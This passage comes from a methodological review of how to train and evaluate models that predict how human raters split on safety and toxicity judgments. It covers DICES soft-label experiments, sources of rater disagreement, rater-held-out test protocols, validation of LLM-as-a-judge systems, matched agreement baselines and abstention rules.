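Wasserstein and Cramér distances apply the same step sizes to every group, which complicates their use if some raters barely distinguish two of the scores. Reporting the gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions at each score boundary, separately for each group, would show where on the scale the errors occur.

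### Soft labels on DICES-990

Kohli repeated the ChaosNLI experiment on panel size with DICES-990, training DeBERTa to predict how raters split between "safe" and "unsafe".

| Ratings per training conversation | KL | Entropy correlation | Share of KL gain | Share of entropy-correlation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.323 | 0.440 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.645 | 90% | 62% |
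| 10 | 0.065 | 0.715 | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.736 | 97% | 90% |
| 58 | 0.054 | 0.771 | 100% | 100% |

As on ChaosNLI, it took fewer ratings to improve KL divergence than entropy correlation. Three ratings per conversation produced 90% of the gain in KL divergence but only 62% of the gain in entropy correlation. The best KL divergence, 0.054, is still well above the noise floor of about 0.008 for panels of this size.

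The model's entropy correlation of 0.771 is higher than a ten-person poll's, which is impressive because the model saw no votes on the test conversations. When Kohli drew ten ratings per conversation, their entropy had a correlation of 0.71 with the full panel's. With 20 ratings, the correlation was 0.86. The comparison is rough because the poll figures aren't limited to the test conversations.

Kohli calls the experiment exploratory and lists six differences from ChaosNLI that could affect the result: two labels instead of three, smaller panels, fewer items, a different task, no earlier training on that task, and a strong imbalance between the labels. The imbalance is especially important for entropy correlation because, when nearly all conversations lean the same way, entropy rises with the size of the minority. A model that can rank conversations by how unsafe they seem will then also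 rank them by how contested they are, even if it has learned nothing else about what divides people.

Kohli reports that 83.5% of the conversations have an "unsafe" majority. This is hard to reconcile with Homan and colleagues' estimates that men in most racial groups had less than a 12.5% chance of rating a conversation "unsafe" in the second round. The labels may have been swapped, but that would not change the scores in the table, because neither KL divergence nor entropy depends on what the labels are called.

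Kohli didn't test label smoothing on DICES, so softening an overconfident model might have produced much of the KL gain. Softening is less likely to explain the gain in entropy correlation, because it barely improved that correlation on ChaosNLI. Kohli also counts 172 raters, close to the full 173, which suggests that most of the flagged raters stayed in the data.

### Error, ambiguity and values

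A 60/40 split on safety could come from different values, vague instructions or raters who misunderstood the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes by modelling the unwritten rules that each DICES-350 rater seemed to follow. A language model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. An algorithm then found a short set of rules that approximated each rater's labels. Each rule classifies a conversation as unsafe if certain concepts occur together. The researchers fitted rules to the expert labels in the same way and looked for differences between the experts' rules and the raters' rules.

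Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as an error, because the task was to judge the reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the researchers think the instructions didn't make clear how to rate either case.

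The researchers fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group to look for differences in values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to find the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Votes from people who judged the wrong thing don't belong in the soft label. Ambiguous instructions need to be rewritten and the items rated again. The model should learn to predict the disagreement that comes from differences in values.

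The method can't yet sort votes this way reliably. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge the rules show what raters disagree about but not why. Someone who flags a polite reply to a hateful message may have misread the task or may believe politeness is the wrong response. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Its accuracy tests used language models as raters on other datasets, where the rules matched 71% to 83% of labels. The human raters each rated only 350 conversations, so some of their rules may fit by chance.

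An older method, Dawid-Skene, estimates one true label for each item along with each rater's error rates, so it treats all disagreement as error. When Kohli applied it to DICES-350, it assigned more than 99% probability to a single label on 98% of conversations. With ten ratings per conversation, its output had a KL divergence of 4.29 from the full panel's split, compared with 0.32 for the raw votes. Filtering out unreliable raters is safer than using a method that assumes each conversation has one true label.

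### A test protocol, worked on one conversation

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of people would call the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree unsafe. Scoring that prediction requires deciding whose split it should match and how to treat "unsure" ratings. In DICES-350, 61 of 104 raters called the reply unsafe, which is 59% if "unsure" counts as not unsafe and 64% if the unsure raters are dropped.

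Changing the population has a larger effect. Of the raters who were neither Black nor White, 36 out of 56 said "unsafe". In a population that is 60% White, 12% Black and 28% other groups, roughly the US mix, the expected share would be

0.60 × 36% + 0.12 × 70% + 0.28 × 64% = 48%.

The majority verdict would change even though no rater had changed their opinion. Fixing the target first keeps a team from crediting a model for matching a panel that differs from the product's users. The 48% is uncertain because it relies heavily on 25 White raters.

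The next step is to hold out raters as well as conversations. For DICES-350, one could divide the 104 raters into four groups of 26, train on the votes of three groups, and test on the fourth group's votes on conversations the model has never seen. Rotating the groups holds out each rater once. Using new conversations helps detect whether the model has memorised its training items, while using new raters helps detect whether it has learned the habits of particular people. This split requires rater IDs, which DICES includes but ChaosNLI doesn't. A random held-out group still comes from the same pool, though, so testing on a different population requires recruiting raters from it.

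When the same 26 people rate every conversation, an unusually strict group shifts all the results in the same direction. Error bars must therefore account for the choice of raters as well as items, or results will look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect in simulations based on DICES-350. They compared two simulated models, one that answered like a fresh sample of raters and a worse one made by randomly altering 30% of such answers. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when the same raters covered all of them.

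In the same simulations, Jensen-Shannon distance and absolute error needed only 1,000 ratings to detect the worse model, compared with 2,500 for KL divergence and 5,000 for accuracy. This favours reporting Jensen-Shannon distance or absolute error alongside a proper score, at least with about 100 raters per conversation, when the bias of these two measures is small.

Suppose the model predicts 80% in all four rounds, so that its prediction can be compared with all 104 raters. Its soft Brier score, which is a proper score, is 2 × (0.80 − 0.587)² = 0.091. Subtracting the estimated noise floor of 0.005 leaves 0.086 as the model's estimated real error, which corresponds to a gap of 21 percentage points. With a panel of five, the floor alone would be about 0.097, more than the whole score here. Subtracting the floor avoids attributing the panel's sampling error to the model, and using a proper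 score prevents a model from scoring better by understating dissent.

Entropy correlation needs many conversations, and this one contributes a single pair of values, 0.72 bits for the prediction and 0.98 for the panel. The model is too certain here, but the correlation would still be high if its predicted entropy were even lower for conversations that divide people less. If it predicted about 0.72 bits for nearly every conversation, the correlation would be low. The measure therefore detects a model whose average distance is reasonable but whose predicted entropy is no higher for contested replies than for clear ones.

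Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average, so the protocol should report results separately for nearly unanimous conversations, divided ones, and those where a small minority says "unsafe". Exact unanimity is probably rare with 104 people answering 16 questions each. The protocol can use the training raters' votes to sort the test conversations into these groups and keep the held-out votes for scoring, so that chance agreement doesn't affect both steps.

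A model is most likely to erase dissent in the small-minority band. If 10% of people say "unsafe", predictions of 1% and 19% have the same soft Brier score, 0.016. KL divergence is 0.14 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so it is worth reporting here too. A simpler check is to compare the average predicted share in this band with the average share among held-out raters.

The last step repeats the scores for each group of raters.

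| Raters | Said "unsafe" | Soft Brier | Noise floor | Estimated real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 104 | 59% | 0.091 | 0.005 | 0.086 |
| 23 Black raters | 70% | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| 25 White raters | 36% | 0.387 | 0.019 | 0.368 |

*Scores for a prediction that 80% of people would say "unsafe".*

The prediction is close to the Black raters' split and far from the White raters'. No single prediction can match both groups, as was also true of men's and women's ratings of irony. Even 53%, halfway between the two groups, would be 17 points off for each. Repeating the test for each group shows which group's ratings the model matches more closely.

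One conversation isn't enough to establish that, especially one that Homan and colleagues picked as an illustration. The gap between the two groups is about 2.3 standard errors, and among 350 conversations a few gaps of that size would occur by chance. A team should average each group's errors over many conversations and subtract that group's floor. Otherwise the model would seem to predict the 13 multiracial raters badly, because their floor is the highest, when the reason is just that there are so few of them.

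### Safety questions with right answers

One objection is that people shouldn't settle some safety questions by voting. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and 70% of raters think the dose is fine, a model that predicts 70% "safe" matches the raters but understates the danger, and calibrating it better to the raters would only reproduce their mistake more accurately.

In DICES-350, one trust and safety expert labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. Aroyo and colleagues report in the DICES paper that the expert label and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The error that Oesterling and colleagues found, judging the user's message instead of the reply, can't explain this imbalance because it produces extra "unsafe" votes.

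The experts aren't necessarily right about all of those conversations. They also write the guidelines for raters, so some of their labels reflect the company's policy more than better knowledge. Experts can settle whether a medical claim is true, but they have less authority over whether a joke demeans someone. On DIVE, the policy raters often passed biased images that the larger and more diverse group found harmful.

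The best answer to the objection is that predicting a split and deciding policy are separate steps. Mishra and colleagues similarly distinguish crowd raters, who indicate what people think is safe, from trained raters, who apply prescribed rules. A company can predict how its users would divide over a reply and still forbid dangerous dosing advice regardless of what they think. For political jokes, it might give the predicted split much more weight, or act when even a small group sees serious harm.

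That reply works only if the company keeps the steps separate. If it trains a filter on the crowd's ratings and blocks whatever most people would call unsafe, the majority vote is setting the policy. On DICES-350, even a perfect filter of this kind would let through the 30% of conversations that only the experts considered unsafe. A team needs an expert label for questions of fact, and should test its predictions of that label separately from its predictions of how the crowd's ratings split.

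## Effects on filtering, abstention and automated judges

The tests so far measure how close a predicted split is to the human one. Products usually act on the prediction, for example by removing a comment or sending it to a moderator, and a prediction close to the human split can still lead to the wrong action.

### Equal distances, opposite decisions

Suppose a platform removes any comment that at least 30% of people find toxic. In a panel of 100, 32 people find one comment toxic, so the platform should remove it.

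| | Predicted "toxic" | Total variation | Soft Brier | KL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 27% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.006 | keep |
| Model G | 37% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 | remove |
| Model H | 60% | 0.28 | 0.157 | 0.160 | remove |

F and G are equally far from the panel by two measures and almost equally far by the third, but G removes the comment while F wrongly leaves it up. H is much farther from the panel by all three measures and still correctly removes the comment.

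On a yes/no question, each of these measures is an average over all the thresholds a platform might choose. Let q be the predicted share and p the human share. If the threshold is picked at random between 0% and 100%, the model and the panel lead to different decisions with probability |q − p|. This probability is the total variation, which therefore weights all wrong decisions equally.

The soft Brier score also reflects how bad each wrong decision is. A threshold t makes sense if leaving a comment up does 1 − t units of harm for each person who finds it toxic, and removing it does t units for each person who doesn't. The wrong decision then does |p − t| more harm per person than the right one. F's mistake adds only 0.02, because the comment is close to the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the extra harm is (q − p)²/2, a quarter of the soft Brier score.

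KL divergence adds up the same extra losses but multiplies each by 1/(t(1 − t)), where t is the threshold. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 21 at 5%, so KL divergence suits a platform that might act on the objections of a small minority.

A team that already knows its threshold can measure the extra loss only at that threshold. Small panels give unbiased estimates of the difference in this loss between two models, because the loss is a sum over people. Counting how often the model and the panel fall on the same side of the threshold is less reliable. If 32% of the population finds a comment toxic, a panel of five will fall below a 30% threshold 49% of the time. However, the loss at a single threshold is poorly suited to training, because it doesn't change until a prediction crosses the threshold.

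### When raters must pick one answer

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate other models' outputs in place of people. They usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with the majority label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this check can favour the wrong judge when raters find more than one answer reasonable but have to choose one.

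For example, 20 people out of 100 might think a comment is clearly toxic, 50 that it clearly isn't, and 30 that either answer is reasonable. If those 30 all choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, the soft label is 20% toxic. If people could select every answer they found reasonable, 50% of them would include "toxic".

One judge has exactly the same views as the people but chooses "toxic" when both answers seem reasonable, so its forced answers split 50/50. A second judge never finds both answers reasonable, and its forced answers split 20/80. KL divergence, JSD and squared error on the forced answers all give the second judge a perfect score, even though only the first shares people's views.

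No choice of divergence can fix this, because the soft label doesn't show how many people were undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers reveal the underlying views only if the options cover every combination of answers a rater might find reasonable. Adding "maybe" to a yes/no question would meet this condition. Whether the 30 undecided people should count towards a 30% removal rule is then a policy question.

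The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), scores judges on two practical tasks. Decision consistency is the proportion of items that the judge and the human raters place on the same side of a threshold. Prevalence bias is the share of items the judge flags minus the share the raters flag. A judge can have no prevalence bias and still be a bad filter. If it flags 30 of 100 comments and the raters flag a different 30, the bias is zero but the consistency is 40%.

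In simulations with 50 artificial judges, the measures selected similarly good judges when the options covered every view, or when people and judges leaned the same way on unclear items. When people and judges leaned in opposite directions, majority agreement selected poor judges, but squared error on the select-all answers still selected the best one. Random rating mistakes mattered less, partly because they affected only the human ratings and so tended to hurt every judge alike.

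### The toxicity experiment

Guerdan and colleagues then tested five language models as judges on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. The raters gave one answer each and were not asked to select all that applied, so the researchers assumed that a proportion β of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried several values of β.

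The table shows which judge each measure selected and that judge's decision consistency at a 50% threshold. Forward KL takes the human split as its first argument, as elsewhere, and squared error here uses the select-all shares.

| Measure used to select the judge | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority agreement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% |
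| Reverse KL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% |
| Forward KL | Mistral Small, 6% | Mistral Small, 52% | Mistral Small, 84% | Mistral Small, 100% |
| Squared error | Mistral Small, 6% | Mistral Small, 52% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 79% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |
| Best available judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Mistral Small, 84% | Mistral Small, 100% |

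The paper's headline result is that usual validation selected a judge 34% worse than the alternative. This figure comes from β = 0.3, where 55% is about a third lower than 84%. But at β = 0, majority agreement selected the best judge, and squared error, which is supposed to allow for unclear items, selected one that was 90% worse.

The consistency figures also show that Mistral Small's first place is odd. Its answers don't depend on β, yet its agreement with people rises from 6% to 100% as β goes from 0 to 0.4. Raising β can only move comments from "not toxic" to "toxic", so at least 94% of the comments must have changed category, and Mistral Small must have labelled all of those toxic. As a filter, it would remove nearly everything. Whether it is the best judge or the worst depends on the true value of β, which nobody measured.

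Guerdan and colleagues defend β = 0.3 by estimating β for the judges. It was 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, which they describe as the two judges closest to people, and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three. This is weak support, because which judge is closest to people depends on β. The experiment does show that such evaluations are very sensitive to β, since raising it from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments at the 50% threshold.

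Both KL rows stay the same because they use only the forced answers, which β doesn't affect. Guerdan and colleagues recommend JSD for teams that have only forced answers, because they found it reliable across settings, although the toxicity comparison above doesn't include it. Forward KL did badly in their later simulations. This may be partly because researchers estimate a judge's split by asking it the same question repeatedly, and any answer it never gives is estimated to have zero probability.

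The later version extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In these tests, standard validation can select a judge that is up to 31% worse than the one selected by the select-all approach. The tasks include ChaosNLI's sentence pairs, summaries with eight ratings each, and chatbot replies with only three. With three raters, JSD has the small-panel bias described earlier and favours judges that understate dissent.

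The select-all answers are again simulated. For the sentence pairs, one assumption is that a proportion β of people who chose "contradiction" would also have accepted "entailment". This looks doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues found that annotators seldom split between those two labels. The appendix proposes collecting both single-choice and select-all answers for about 200 items and estimating the conversion from them. That would be cheap and far better than guessing β, though it assumes the same conversion applies to every item.

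### Unequal baselines on contested items

Even with a clear question, agreement scores can make a judge look better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, criticise the common practice of counting exact matches, which ignores agreement by chance. If 90% of replies are labelled "safe", a judge that always answers "safe" matches 90% of the labels.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse. Researchers often score an automated judge against the median of all the human ratings, then compare that alpha with the alpha between individual humans. The two aren't comparable, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating and so is easier for the judge to match.

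He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, give humans the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the others. They reanalysed three software engineering datasets in which people had rated code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' short notes about each change).

| What people rated | Judge against median | Humans against each other | One human against the others' median |
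|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of code summaries (Java) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| How well a commit message describes the change | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| How well it explains the reason | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, contested messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge beats humans in each of the last three rows by the usual comparison. With the matched baseline, it falls behind on the full set of commit messages and on readability, though the readability gap could be chance. Its lead on contested messages shrinks from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. A small lead of 0.07 remains when the researchers compare the judge with each person separately.

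Selecting contested items can also make a new rater look like a better judge than the original two, even when all three come from the same population. Suppose people are equally likely to rate a summary 2, 3 or 4. If researchers select only summaries that got a 2 from one rater and a 4 from another, those two raters will always be two points apart. A third rater will be only 0.67 points, on average, from their median of 3.

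He and colleagues showed this with real ratings. On code summaries where all three raters gave different scores for adequacy, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched human baseline by 0.43 in both programming languages. They then used one of the three raters as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. So a lead on contested items is not evidence that a judge is better than people.

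The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several agents. Each agreed with the median more closely than the original judges did in at most four of nine comparisons. The researchers reused the prompts from the original studies, which may have held the newer models back.

He and colleagues propose a summary score that runs from 0 for random ratings to 1 for human-level agreement and gives contested items less weight. Half of the commit messages are contested on the question of reasons, but they get only 17% of the weight. This weighting is sensible for a judge that must give one rating, but it discounts the items that matter most for a model of disagreement.

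Scores for whole splits need a matched baseline even more. If a population splits 60/40, one person's vote has an expected soft Brier score of 0.48 against that split, while a blind 50/50 guess scores 0.02. Almost any model beats a single person by this standard, because a person gives only one answer. It is fairer to compare the model with a panel of m people, whose soft label has an expected score of 0.48/m. An error of 0.02 is then as good as polling 24 people. Averaging both quantities over many items would give an equivalent panel size, which non-specialists can understand.

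### Judges that predict the split

Developers can train a judge to predict how people would divide, instead of choosing among judges that give one answer. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues trained language models to write out the probability that people would prefer one chatbot answer to another. A model that writes out this probability can still explain its reasoning, and it needs only one run instead of the many required for repeated sampling.

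For pairs with ten labels, they used the ordinary next-word loss, which doesn't account for 0.6 being closer to 0.7 than 0.1 is. For single labels, they used the two proper rewards described earlier, one based on the Brier score and the other on the logarithm.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: squared error | ECE | Agreement with majority | Qwen-2.5-7B: squared error | ECE | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
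| Untrained, model's own probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Trained on ten-label shares | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85% | 0.119 | 0.147 | 82% |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |

On Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE and a lower squared error than two of the three trained versions, although Li and colleagues write that their methods beat the calibration baselines on every metric. Temperature scaling achieved 81% of the Brier reward's improvement in squared error on Gemma and 68% on Qwen, roughly what recalibration achieved in the earlier experiments.

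Training with the Brier reward raised the judge's agreement with the majority by 6 percentage points on Gemma and 12 on Qwen. Temperature scaling cannot change this agreement because it leaves the judge's preferred answer unchanged. It can still change decisions made at other thresholds, such as a rule that acts when the judge predicts that 30% of people will object.

Because Gemini produced the labels, the calibration figures measure how well the judges predict Gemini, not people. On PandaLM, a separate dataset with human preferences, the trained Gemma agreed with people 73% of the time and beat GPT-4. That supports its choice of answers but doesn't test how well it predicts the way people split.

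### When a model should abstain

A system can also decline to decide and pass an item to a person, usually when the model's highest probability is low. This rule misses items on which the model is confident but people are divided. Khurana and colleagues found that such items are common in hate speech.

Crowd-Calibrator uses the distance between the model's predicted split and the crowd's to decide when to abstain. On hate speech and natural language inference, it did better than existing abstention methods in some comparisons and about as well in others. The modest gain isn't surprising, because new posts have no votes and the system has to estimate the crowd's split. If that estimate were very good, the system could use it as the prediction.

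The choice of distance affects which items go to a human reviewer. Suppose 60% of people call one post hateful and the model predicts 80%, while 90% call another hateful and the model predicts 99%.

| | Total variation | JSD | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% hateful, model predicts 80% | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.105 |
| 90% hateful, model predicts 99% | 0.09 | 0.022 | 0.144 |

A reviewer with time for only one post would check the first under total variation or JSD, and the second under KL divergence. KL is better for catching cases where the model gives a minority view almost no probability. Checking the first post is more useful for avoiding decisions that most people would reject, because its majority is much narrower.

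When the system applies a fixed rule, the most useful comments to review are those near the threshold, and neither distance nor entropy is quite the right guide to them. Under the 30% removal rule, a comment that 50% of people find toxic has the highest possible entropy, 1 bit, but is well above the threshold. A comment that 28% find toxic has a lower entropy of 0.86 bits but is much closer to the threshold. If a model's predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points, the comments worth reviewing are those it predicts 20% to 40% of people will find toxic.
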